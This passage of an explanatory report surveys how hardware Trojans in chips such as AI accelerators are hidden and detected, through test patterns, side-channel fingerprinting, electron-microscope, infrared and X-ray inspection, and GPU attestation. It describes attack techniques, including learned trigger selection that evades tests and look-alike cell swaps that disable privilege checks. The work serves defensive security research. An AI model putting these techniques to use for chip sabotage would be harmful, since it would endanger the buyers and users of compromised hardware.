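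The number of patterns is also tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris simulated a circuit for DES, an older encryption standard that processes 64 bits at a time. Commercial test software needed only 163 patterns for full coverage of the circuit.

Trying each of the 2<sup>64</sup> combinations once for the 64-wire trigger described earlier would take about 585 years at a billion a second, and a tester would find the right one after about 292 years on average. Finding the right combination for a 32-wire trigger would take at most 4.3 seconds, but an attacker could add a counter so that the combination has to occur a thousand times before anything happens.

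The chip's built-in test circuitry lets a tester set internal registers directly, which makes some rare states easier to reach. However, *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes how an attacker can connect the Trojan to the signal that turns on test mode, so that it stays inactive during those tests. And no check of outputs will find a Trojan that leaks a key by radio and leaves every output correct.

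### Tests aimed at rarely active signals

Because attackers favour wires that rarely take a particular value, a defender can simulate the design, find those wires and write test patterns for them. MERO, a method published in 2009, generates patterns until every rare wire has taken its rare value a set number of times. This is meant to produce some patterns that also activate several rare wires together. TARMAC, from 2021, searches for large groups of rare wires that a single pattern can activate. A pattern that activates a group of 20 wires tests all 4,845 four-wire triggers that an attacker could build from them.

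Published detection rates for MERO, TARMAC and two similar methods ranged from 79% to 96%. But their developers had tested them on Trojans whose trigger wires were chosen at random from the rare ones. Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) argued in *ATTRITION* that a real attacker would choose these wires more carefully, and trained a program to do so.

The program uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It picks rare wires one at a time to build a trigger. It receives a penalty if no input could activate the chosen wires together, because such a trigger would never work, and a reward if it completes a trigger that a test is unlikely to activate. Without access to the defender's test patterns, it generates random groups of wires that can be active together and avoids any combination that appears in one of them. One small processor had 1,005 rare wires,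 which can form about 42 billion four-wire triggers.

Gohil and colleagues inserted 100 random Trojans and 100 chosen by the program into each of eight designs. They tried to detect the Trojans with TARMAC and with MaxSense, which generates test patterns that maximize switching in a Trojan's gates and minimize it in the rest of the chip. A Trojan counted as detected by MaxSense if it changed the chip's switching activity by more than 10%.

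| Design | Logic gates | Evaded TARMAC (random → chosen) | Evaded MaxSense (random → chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small benchmark circuits, average | 1,801–3,513 | 1% → 58% | 16% → 68% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 1% → 88% | 100% → 97% |
| mor1kx processor | 158,265 | 1% → 87% | 99% → 97% |
| AES encryption circuit | 161,161 | 48% → 99% | 0% → 100% |
| GPS module | 193,141 | 62% → 95% | 100% → 100% |

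Across the eight designs, TARMAC detected about 85% of the random Trojans but only 25% of the chosen ones. When Gohil and colleagues combined the patterns from all the output-based methods, they still missed 64% of the chosen Trojans. Trojans with triggers of more than four wires were even harder to detect.

The MaxSense results are more mixed. On average, 83% of the chosen Trojans evaded MaxSense, compared with 45% of the random ones, but in three of the four larger designs it missed nearly all Trojans of both kinds. Gohil and colleagues also report that their Trojans were on average 211 times less visible to MaxSense than random ones. The AES circuit accounts for almost all of that figure, and the average for the other seven designs is about 3.

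The experiment was done entirely in simulation. Gohil and colleagues also wrote their own versions of seven of the eight detection methods because the originals were not public, and the originals might perform better. A defender could respond by writing test patterns for the triggers the program tends to select. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to discount any detection rate measured on random Trojans.

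### Fingerprinting chips by their side channels

A Trojan that never activates still consists of transistors, which draw a little current, and its trigger slows the wires it is attached to. UNM gives the power a chip uses as

*P* = (½*CV*<sup>2</sup> + *QV*) *f N* + *I*<sub>leak</sub>*V*.

The first part of a chip's power use is switching power. It depends on the supply voltage *V*, the clock frequency *f*, the amount of switching *N*, the capacitance *C* that each switch charges and the charge *Q* lost as a gate changes state. The second part is leakage, which flows whether or not anything switches, so it includes the current of a dormant Trojan. The slower the chip runs, the larger leakage's share of the total.

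Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues published the founding experiment in 2007, in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. In their procedure, the tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs through each one, and measures a side channel such as power use, repeating the measurement until the random errors average out. The tester then takes these chips apart to confirm that they match the design. Their measurements show how much clean chips differ because of *process variation*, the small physical differences between chips made from the same design. The tester then runs the same inputs through the remaining chips and flags any whose measurements fall outside the normal spread.

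Simply comparing total power would miss most Trojans, so Agrawal and colleagues used statistics to identify the main patterns by which clean chips differ, such as one chip drawing more current than another throughout the test. They then removed these patterns from each measurement. Clean chips are much more alike in what remains, which makes a small Trojan easier to see.

They tested this on simulated encryption circuits with process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%. The Trojans in one circuit ranged from 0.01% to 1.4% of its size. UNM reports that the method could find Trojans roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of the chip's size. But Jin and Makris point out that it worked when the Trojan was relatively large and the variation relatively low, and that a small Trojan could escape detection when the variation reached 7.5%.

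Even the best of those results would leave a lot of room for hidden changes in an AI accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and 0.01% of that is 8 million, more than twice as many as Intel's original Pentium had.

Jin and Makris measured delays instead, because a Trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip can still add noticeably to the delay along one path. They simulated 990 clean chips and 800 with Trojans, and recorded 10,432 delays for each. They grouped each chip's delays by the circuit's 64 outputs and reduced each group to three numbers, which they plotted as a point. For each output, they drew the smallest convex shape that contained all the clean chips' points. They considered a chip suspect if its point lay far outside the shape for any output.

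This method caught every Trojan that could change a signal inside the circuit, including one that took up only 0.13% of the area. It was less reliable at detecting a counter that was attached to a wire but never altered the signal, because the counter added less delay.

Jin and Makris's simulated chips were simpler than real ones. The speed of each type of cell varied from chip to chip, but identical cells on the same chip behaved alike, and the delay measurements had no errors. Kocabas and Bayrakci, in *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection Under Realistic Variations*, make a similar criticism of most power-based studies, which they say either lack a realistic model of process variation or use large Trojans that are easy to detect.

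### A small signal among varying chips

Suppose an accelerator uses 1,000 watts and a Trojan draws 0.01% of that, or 0.1 watts. If clean chips typically differ from the average by 5%, or 50 watts, that variation is 500 times as large as the Trojan's effect. Measuring the same chip repeatedly does not help, because process variation is a real difference between chips rather than a measurement error. Someone comparing average power would need about 4.5 million clean chips and 4.5 million altered ones for the difference to reach three standard errors, enough to distinguish it clearly from chance.

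Measuring part of a chip at a time makes a Trojan easier to detect. If the accelerator had 1,000 regions that used equal amounts of power, the same Trojan would add 10% to the power of one region. Neighbouring regions also tend to vary together, so a tester can use one as a reference for the next. If this reduces the variation to 1%, the Trojan stands out clearly. But measuring more regions creates more chances for a false alarm. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a clean chip with 1,000 regions would set off about three on average.

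UNM describes a 2010 experiment in which Aarestad and colleagues tested regional measurement on 45 chips made in a 65 nm process. They measured the current entering each chip through four separate supply connections. The total current varied from chip to chip, but the currents through any two connections rose and fell together, and extra current drawn near one of them disturbed that relationship. The chips contained transistors that could imitate a Trojan at any of 4,000 locations. They tried nine of these locations, with currents from 8 to 62 microamperes, and detected more of the imitation Trojans after correcting for differences in each chip's power wiring. For a clean reference, they used the same 45 chips with the imitation Trojans switched off, a reference that a buyer would not have.

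Designers can also build sensors into the chip. A ring oscillator, the loop of gates that Perez and Pagliarini used to leak a key, slows down when its supply voltage drops, so a network of them can reveal unexpected current nearby. In *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012) had 40 chips made with such a network and deliberate Trojans, using a 90 nm process. In *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine tested a grid of voltage sensors on 24 FPGA boards.

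One of the best recent results is in Pintur's 2025 master's thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*. Pintur used ring oscillators on 28 nm devices and correctly classified every one as having or not having a benchmark Trojan. Pintur also fed random inputs to a circuit while monitoring its power use. Power use changed when a Trojan activated, but random inputs were an impractical way to find the trigger.

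Other researchers send a signal into the chip. A Trojan's wires and transistors slightly change the chip's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, even while the Trojan is dormant. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) transmitted a signal towards a chip and measured the reflection. *ChipletQuake* (2025) puts the sensor on one piece of silicon to check the piece beside it in the same package. With 500 measurements of each version, the sensor could distinguish an AES circuit containing a Trojan from a clean one. However, both versions ran on the same programmable silicon, so the test avoided the process variation that would make two manufactured chips harder to compare.

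The identical arithmetic units in an AI accelerator are well suited to comparison with one another. This might reveal a Trojan in one unit, but it would miss a change made to every unit, such as the rewired multipliers that Heidary and Joardar simulated. Dorschel and colleagues expect swapped look-alike cells to be very difficult to detect with electrical or side-channel methods, though they did not test this.

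### When no clean chip exists

Fingerprinting requires a golden chip, and the buyer may not have one if the foundry altered a mask. If every chip in a batch contains the same Trojan, none is an outlier. Lecomte and colleagues designed their sensors on the assumption that an attacker alters whole production lots.

Agrawal and colleagues propose measuring a few chips and then taking them apart, so the fingerprint is only as reliable as the microscope inspection. Another option is to have a small batch made at a trusted foundry. *LASCA*, a 2020 paper on delay measurements, rejects this because small batches usually cost too much and each foundry's process is different, so a chip from the trusted foundry would differ from a suspect chip made elsewhere even if neither contained a Trojan.

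Simulation avoids the need for a clean chip. The designer still has the original design and can calculate how fast the chip should run or what signals it should emit, but the error in that calculation must be smaller than the Trojan's effect. *LASCA* trains a model to correct the designer's timing estimates and uses the corrected estimates as the reference. This should work best for a Trojan that slows only a few paths, because the other paths show how the estimates need adjusting. If the foundry weakened transistors throughout the chip, training the model on measurements from those chips could build the effect of the sabotage into the reference. The foundry also supplies the process data that simulations depend on, so a dishonest foundry could try to falsify that data to make its chips look normal.

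Ismari and colleagues (2016), whose method UNM also describes, measure the delay of the same path on many chips and average the results. Random process variation tends to cancel out, while the delay from a Trojan in the shared mask remains because every chip has it. They then compare the average with a single simulation of the original design. This is a sensible way to detect an altered mask, although averaging would dilute the effect of a Trojan present in only some of the chips. The method also needs a timer on the chip, and theirs measured in steps of about 25 picoseconds. Yang and colleagues' analog trigger delayed its wire by only 1.2 picoseconds, so a tester would have to detect a shift of about a twentieth of one step.

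Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, try to detect always-active Trojans without any reference. They object that simulations require accurate modelling and access to a trusted design. They record a chip's radio emissions, divide the recording into short segments and use statistical software to count the distinct groups of signals, then repeat the count with segments of other lengths. In a clean AES circuit, the number of groups changed considerably with segment length because different lengths captured different stages of the encryption. With a key-leaking Trojan in the circuit, the number was lower and stayed at around three over the middle range of lengths.

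Tahghigh and Salmani compared one clean circuit with one altered version, using 500 recordings, and give no error rates. They also set no fixed threshold, so it is unclear how a tester with a single unfamiliar chip would decide whether its count was suspiciously steady. A simple, repetitive circuit might produce a similarly steady count without a Trojan. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) covers Trojans that wait for a trigger. It reports distinguishing four of them in an AES circuit on an FPGA board, but only once they were active, so a tester would still have to find the trigger.

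Machine learning methods also need trustworthy reference data. The method in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) classifies power measurements as showing no Trojan, a dormant one or an active one. Training such a classifier requires labelled examples of each. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes training only on legitimate devices and flagging anything that differs, including altered firmware. This could suit a data-centre operator worried about tampering in transit, but if every chip left the foundry with the same Trojan, the model would learn the Trojan's power use as normal.

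## Comparing the silicon with the design under a microscope

Inspectors use electrical tests and side-channel measurements to look for the effects of a Trojan. A microscope can show the altered circuit itself, even if the Trojan is dormant and its trigger almost never occurs. The inspector doesn't need a Trojan-free chip for comparison, because the designer's layout file records which cell belongs in each position. But the most detailed inspections destroy the chip and take days even for a small one, so a buyer can examine only a sample of the chips.

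### From a finished chip to a list of suspect cells

A chip's standard cells are at the bottom, in and just above the silicon, with the wiring stacked on top of them. An inspector can reach the cells more easily from the back, where there is only silicon to remove, than from the top, where the metal layers would have to be stripped off one by one.

In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues prepared a smart-card chip by cutting it out of the card, dissolving the surrounding resin in acid and thinning the silicon with a computer-controlled polishing machine that can leave a layer only one or two micrometres thick. The machine tracks the chip's curvature as it works, because chips are not flat and simple polishing would remove more silicon in some places than in others.

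A scanning electron microscope then scans the exposed surface with a beam of electrons, building a picture pixel by pixel. Sharper pictures take much longer. For a chip 1.5 millimetres square, Vashistha and colleagues list times from 6 seconds, at settings too coarse to show a change, to more than 265 hours. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists an even slower setting that takes over 30 days. An inspector has to find the fastest setting that still shows the features distinguishing one cell from another.

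The result is thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches together and aligns with the layout file. Small stitching errors add up across the chip, so shifting and rotating the combined picture may not be enough to match it to the layout. Once the picture and layout match, the software looks up each cell's position in the layout file and cuts out that part of the picture.

Next, the software checks each cell. Where the layout has a filler cell, the software looks for *vias*, the vertical connections between layers, which show up as bright dots. Vias there suggest that somebody has replaced the filler with a logic cell. The software compares each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of a cell that has the same label, and a person examines any that look too different.

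Comparing cells of the same type largely avoids the problem of the foundry's legitimate edits, which affect all of them in much the same way. The designer also doesn't have to hand over the complete design. The chip designs in the public dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label showing which cells are of the same type. An inspector can use them to search for swapped cells without learning how the cells are connected.

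This approach would miss an alteration that a foundry made in the same way to every copy of a cell type, because the reference picture would contain it too. Checking only the cells would also miss a change to the wiring above them, such as the swapped adder inputs in Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack. To find that, an inspector would also have to image the metal layers, which is much closer to reverse engineering the whole chip. In *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, Lippmann, Bette and colleagues describe a German project to develop such a process for chips at 40 nm and below, which they tried on a design containing experimental Trojans.

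### A test on four real chips

The best public test of cell-by-cell inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023). It used four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, and their layout files. A red team made ten changes for each chip, replacing four filler cells with logic cells and six logic cells with different ones. A blue team then had to find the changes.

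The red team could not alter finished chips, so it altered the layout files. The inspector looks for any difference between the chip and the file, so it does not matter which one was changed.

| Process | Cells | Area inspected | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
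| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found all 16 logic cells that had replaced fillers, which suggests that the method would be good at detecting circuitry added in spare space, as in Perez and Pagliarini's attack. All three misses were replaced logic cells on the 28 nm chip. Only six cells had been replaced on that chip, so although the blue team found 50% of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

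Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells examined. The total in the table is 3.4 million, presumably because it includes fillers. Some false alarms came from dust or debris, which affected the pictures of 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. Puschner and colleagues expect better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips.

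The test was realistic in that it used ordinary manufactured chips and the blue team didn't know what the red team had changed. The changes themselves were less realistic, because the red team placed them at random and didn't have to make them useful to an attacker or make them look like the cells they replaced.

### Scaling up to an AI accelerator

Suppose that half of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 are in standard cells, with the rest mostly in memory, and that an average cell has eight transistors. The chip then has 5 billion standard cells. At 500 false alarms per 1.5 million cells, an inspection would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. Dismissing them at one minute each would take about 28,000 hours, or a year's work for 14 people.

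A second chip would help a great deal if the foundry had altered a mask, because the Trojan would be in the same place on both chips and specks of dust would not. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 1 in 3,000, only about 560 of the 5 billion cells would be flagged by mistake on both chips. The real number would be higher, because some false alarms come from cells that are hard to tell apart on any chip. Keeping only the alarms that appear on both chips would also discard a Trojan that was present in only one.

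Imaging may be the bigger obstacle. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image an accelerator of 800 square millimetres. The accelerator's cells are also smaller than those on the 28 nm chip, so it may need smaller pixels, and halving the width of each pixel would quadruple their number. Several microscopes could share the work. If the buyer is looking for an altered mask, each microscope could image a different part of a different chip, because every chip should contain the same change.

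A buyer could also inspect only the most sensitive parts, such as the circuits that control access to memory. That would take much less time, but an attacker who expected it could put most of the Trojan elsewhere.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to investigate why the blue team had missed changes only at 28 nm. The pictures might have been too blurred, which a better microscope would fix, or some cells with different functions might have almost the same shape, in which case sharper pictures might not help.

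They compared cells by the positions of their vias. For each type of cell, they took 50 examples, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the errors in individual pictures. They then laid one cell type over another and counted a pair of vias as matching if they were closer together than half the smallest spacing the process allows. If *m* vias match and *u* have no partner, the similarity score is

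*S* = *m* / (*m* + *u*).

Two cells with 12 matching vias and 4 unmatched ones score 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical. Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells with equal widths and different functions. An attacker can swap cells of equal width without moving the neighbouring cells.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes, but 0.5 at 28 nm. A few pairs had identical patterns:

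| Process | Pairs scoring 1 | Functions of the paired cells |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0 (highest score 0.97) | – |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

The two cells in each of these pairs give opposite outputs for the same inputs. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same. A buffer passes its input on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions".

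The number of pairs is only a rough guide to the danger, because an attacker can swap only cells that the design uses. The 90 nm chip contained about 8,300 cells belonging to its identical pair, which gave an attacker far more choice than the 40 nm chip, which had just 31 belonging to its own pair.

Via positions also worked well for finding less carefully chosen swaps. Dorschel and colleagues flagged a cell if another type in the library fitted its vias better than the type named in the layout file. This method found all 24 logic cells that the red team had replaced, including the three that the blue team had missed. At 28 nm, it reduced the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. A similar proportional reduction on the accelerator would cut the false alarms from 1.7 million to about 440,000.

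The results were worse on some of the other chips. At 65 nm the method raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with 6 for the original one, because it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues report fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a drop on only two. At 40 nm the number rose from 11 to 16. They recommend using both methods together, since each handles flaws that cause errors in the other.

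The method found all 24 changes, but it might not catch a skilled attacker. When Dorschel and colleagues tested what would happen if someone swapped the most similar cells, their method missed nearly all the swaps between cells with identical via patterns. Better images of the vias could not fix this, because the patterns are the same.

### A processor without working privilege checks

To find out what an attacker could do with such swaps, Dorschel and colleagues prepared complete layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor, in the 65 nm and 28 nm processes. A processor normally checks whether a program has permission to carry out an operation reserved for the operating system or firmware. They disabled this check with three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm version and two swaps between inverters and buffers in the 28 nm version.

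After the swaps, the circuit always gave permission, so any program could read cryptographic keys from protected memory or bypass firmware checks. The replacement cells connected to the existing wires in the same places, so nothing else in the layout had to change.

The swaps worked in detailed simulations of the finished layouts, but Dorschel and colleagues did not have the altered processors made. They argued that the swaps would be invisible because the pictures from the earlier test showed nearly all the cells involved. This argument is weaker for the 65 nm version than for the 28 nm one, because the 65 nm library has no pair of cells with identical vias, so an inspector would have some chance of noticing the swaps.

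The Trojan also has no trigger, so a tester could expose it by running an ordinary program that attempts a forbidden operation and seeing the processor allow it. A version activated only by a secret signal would need many more swaps, each requiring a suitable pair of cells already in the right place in the design. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny, hard-to-see change can have severe consequences, but it leaves open whether somebody could build a well-hidden trigger in the same way.

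Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to images like the ones they used. Other techniques can show differences in doping, and might distinguish some of the pairs that look identical or reveal a change made only to the doping. Producing such images evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. They also expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, where cells are more regular. However, they examined only one library for each of four processes, none newer than 28 nm.

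Designers can avoid using cells that look identical, with little effect on the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm, the processor's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. A malicious foundry would still have the excluded cells in its library, but none of them would look identical to a cell in the design. Designers have to exclude the cells before sending off the layout, so this doesn't help a buyer whose chips already exist.

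### Looking through the chip with infrared light

Infrared inspection leaves the chip intact. Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect part of that range with its infrared filter removed. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) shone infrared light through the backs of chips and photographed the reflections from the lowest layer of wiring. The chips stayed on their circuit boards, and each exposure took only a few seconds.

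Huang's pictures show details down to about one micrometre. A typical logic cell at 28 nm is 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera cannot identify individual cells, let alone their vias. It can show the number and size of memory blocks and other large parts. This would expose many of the fake graphics cards described earlier, because an older processor has a different arrangement of blocks, whatever is engraved on it.

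*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes getting sharper infrared pictures by placing a silicon hemisphere against the back of the chip to act as a lens. But infrared light has a much longer wavelength than the features it would have to resolve, and Vashistha and colleagues conclude that infrared inspection would miss small Trojans.

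Huang suggests combining the camera with a self-test. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the right answers to a simple test. If the test also depended on a record of the chip's earlier activity, the Trojan would have to track that too. Huang estimates that at 28 nm, storing a few extra bits would alter several square micrometres of the chip, enough to change how it reflected infrared light. This is a rough calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the added circuitry is all in one place. The combined method gives no protection against look-alike swaps that leave the self-test's results unchanged.

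When a chip is sent to a laboratory for inspection, somebody could tamper with it on the way back. Infrared inspection avoids this risk because a buyer with a camera can inspect the actual chip that will go into service. The method works only if the buyer has a reliable picture of how the chip should look and the back of the silicon is exposed, as it is in many phone chips and in the flip-chip packages common among powerful processors.

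### X-rays

X-rays can pass through a whole chip, but ordinary X-ray machines show little more than the outline of the silicon and the wires that connect it to the package. The most detailed X-ray pictures come from *ptychography*, in which the operator moves the chip through an X-ray beam in tiny steps and records the pattern of scattered rays at each position. A computer then works out what structure would have produced all the patterns. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

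Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that this technique has reached a resolution of 4 nanometres. However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of a chip with an ion beam.

A related method, laminography, tilts the chip so that it can stay in one piece. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) used it to examine the wiring of a 16 nm chip. They compared part of the lowest metal layer with the layout file and found that the connections matched. They then put a false wiring pattern into the file, as Puschner and colleagues later did with cells, and their software found the discrepancy. Unlike inspecting cells from the back, this method could in principle reveal changes that affect only the wiring.

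The method is far too slow to be practical for a large chip. Imaging a circular area 40 micrometres across took 60 hours at a resolution of 19 nanometres. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take over 4,000 years. Holler and colleagues projected that better X-ray sources and optics could provide 10,000 times as much usable light, enough to image a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in less than 30 hours. The accelerator would then take about two and three-quarter years, though at a resolution too coarse for its finest wires. The chip would also be too big for their microscope, which accepts areas up to 1.2 centimetres square.

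Smaller laboratories can do without a synchrotron if they accept less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team built at NIST around an electron microscope. The microscope's beam produces X-rays when it strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. The team imaged a tiny part of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector, and they think less than two hours would have been enough. They still had to thin the chip from both sides. They report that commercial X-ray machines usually resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre.

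| Method | Finest detail | Area or volume covered, and time | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope (Puschner and colleagues) | Individual vias at 28 nm | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | Destroyed |
| Infrared camera (Huang) | About 1 µm | A small chip in seconds | None; it can stay on its board |
| Synchrotron laminography (Holler and colleagues) | 19 nm | 0.0013 mm² in 60 hours | Stays in one piece |
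| Synchrotron laminography, overview (Holler and colleagues) | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | Stays in one piece |
| Laboratory X-rays (Fonseca and colleagues) | 75–80 nm | 1,200 µm³ in 10 hours | Thinned from both sides |

### Wiring on the back of the newest chips

Both the infrared and the electron-microscope methods depend on the back of the chip being plain silicon, but manufacturers are starting to move the wires that supply power there. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel has put its 18A process into production with this design, while Samsung planned to introduce it in its 2 nm process and TSMC in its A16 process.

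The metal blocks infrared light, so a camera like Huang's would show only the power wires. It also hinders debugging with focused ion beams, as Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains. Manufacturers also need to see inside their own chips, so they have a strong incentive to find alternatives. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) includes a new way to strip the metal from the back of a 2 nm chip. An inspector could use such a method to reach the cells. But several layers of metal are harder to remove cleanly than plain silicon, and any residue or damage could cause more false alarms.

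X-rays can pass through the extra metal. This makes them more important for future chips, but it doesn't make them any faster.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips in a large delivery contain a Trojan, and the buyer picks *n* of them at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the foundry altered a mask used for every chip, a single sample is enough. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.01% are altered, the same sample has a 3% chance, and the buyer would need about 30,000 samples to raise that to 95%. In a delivery of 100,000 accelerators, ten would be altered, and the buyer would have to destroy more than a quarter of the delivery to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

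These figures assume that the inspection never misses a Trojan. If it has a probability *d* of detecting the Trojan in an altered chip, *f* in the formula becomes *fd*. With *d* = 0.5, the share of replaced cells that the blue team found at 28 nm, a sample of 300 chips has a 78% chance of exposing 1% contamination. This calculation assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect the change. If the attacker swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope, the inspector would miss the swap on every chip, however large the sample.

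The sample must also be random. A supplier who chose the chips for inspection could choose unaltered ones, and an insider who knew which boxes the buyer would open could keep the altered chips out of them. The buyer should pick the sample after delivery, from the chips due to go into service.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million. A government or a large AI company could afford that, but imaging all 300 completely at the speed of the 28 nm test would take about 1,000 years of microscope time. A realistic programme would image a few chips completely to look for changes in the masks, and only small, sensitive areas of the others. Measuring the side channels of the few chips before imaging them completely would also provide a reference for Agrawal and colleagues' fingerprinting.

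Even a small chance of detection could matter to a foundry that makes repeated deliveries. If 0.01% of the chips in each delivery were altered and the buyer could fully inspect 300 chips per delivery, the chance of finding at least one altered chip would rise from 3% after one delivery to 45% after 20. A foundry that depends on its reputation might not accept that risk, but an attacker who needed to alter only ten machines in a single delivery probably would.

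## Proving where a chip came from

A buyer who examines a few chips under a microscope learns about the rest of the delivery only if the other chips came from the same factory and nobody has opened or swapped them since. Manufacturers have several tools for showing this, but buyers can easily mistake evidence for one of these conditions for evidence of another.

| What the buyer wants to know | What helps to answer it |
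|---|---|
| Is this the device that left the factory? | A secret key or physical fingerprint in the chip, with the maker's certificate |
| Who has held it since? | Custody records, and seals on boxes and cases |
| Does it match its design? | Electrical tests, side-channel measurements, microscope inspection |

A chip's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and everyone who has held it since. A chip has *integrity* if it matches its intended design. A chip can have a complete and truthful provenance record and still contain a Trojan, because the foundry named in the record may have inserted it. NIST's definition of provenance also covers changes to a component, according to a presentation shared by ANSI, the US standards institute. However, the record includes only the changes that someone enters, and a saboteur won't enter theirs.

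### How a GPU identifies itself

A device can prove its identity with a secret that never leaves it. Each NVIDIA data-centre GPU has a private key fixed in fuses on the chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how a computer can use it to check the GPU:

1. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the GPU, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.
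2. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with *hashes* of its firmware, short codes that change if the firmware changes. This produces a second key, for signing reports. Different firmware would produce a different key.
3. The buyer's computer collects a chain of five certificates leading from the second key back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
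4. The computer sends the GPU a random number as a challenge. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the number, so an attacker can't pass off a recording of an earlier report.
5. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The computer compares these with the values NVIDIA publishes.

The result is a list of separate findings. For example, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a finding on whether the signature on the driver's reference values is genuine, and a warning if NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold.

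A failed check does not always mean tampering. NVIDIA has warned that some of its Hopper GPUs fail the check after a legitimate repair, in which diagnostic software permanently switches off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes one of the measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the new value.

A server has many other parts, so some manufacturers also sign a list of the components they installed and their serial numbers. Dell sells this as Secured Component Verification. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the serial numbers of the installed parts and compares them with the signed list. This would expose a swapped network card or memory module, but not an implant that has no serial number and that the server doesn't detect.

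### Fingerprints from process variation

A chip can also use a circuit called a *physically unclonable function* (PUF) to derive its secret from process variation instead of storing one. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes the result as a digital fingerprint that is hard to clone.

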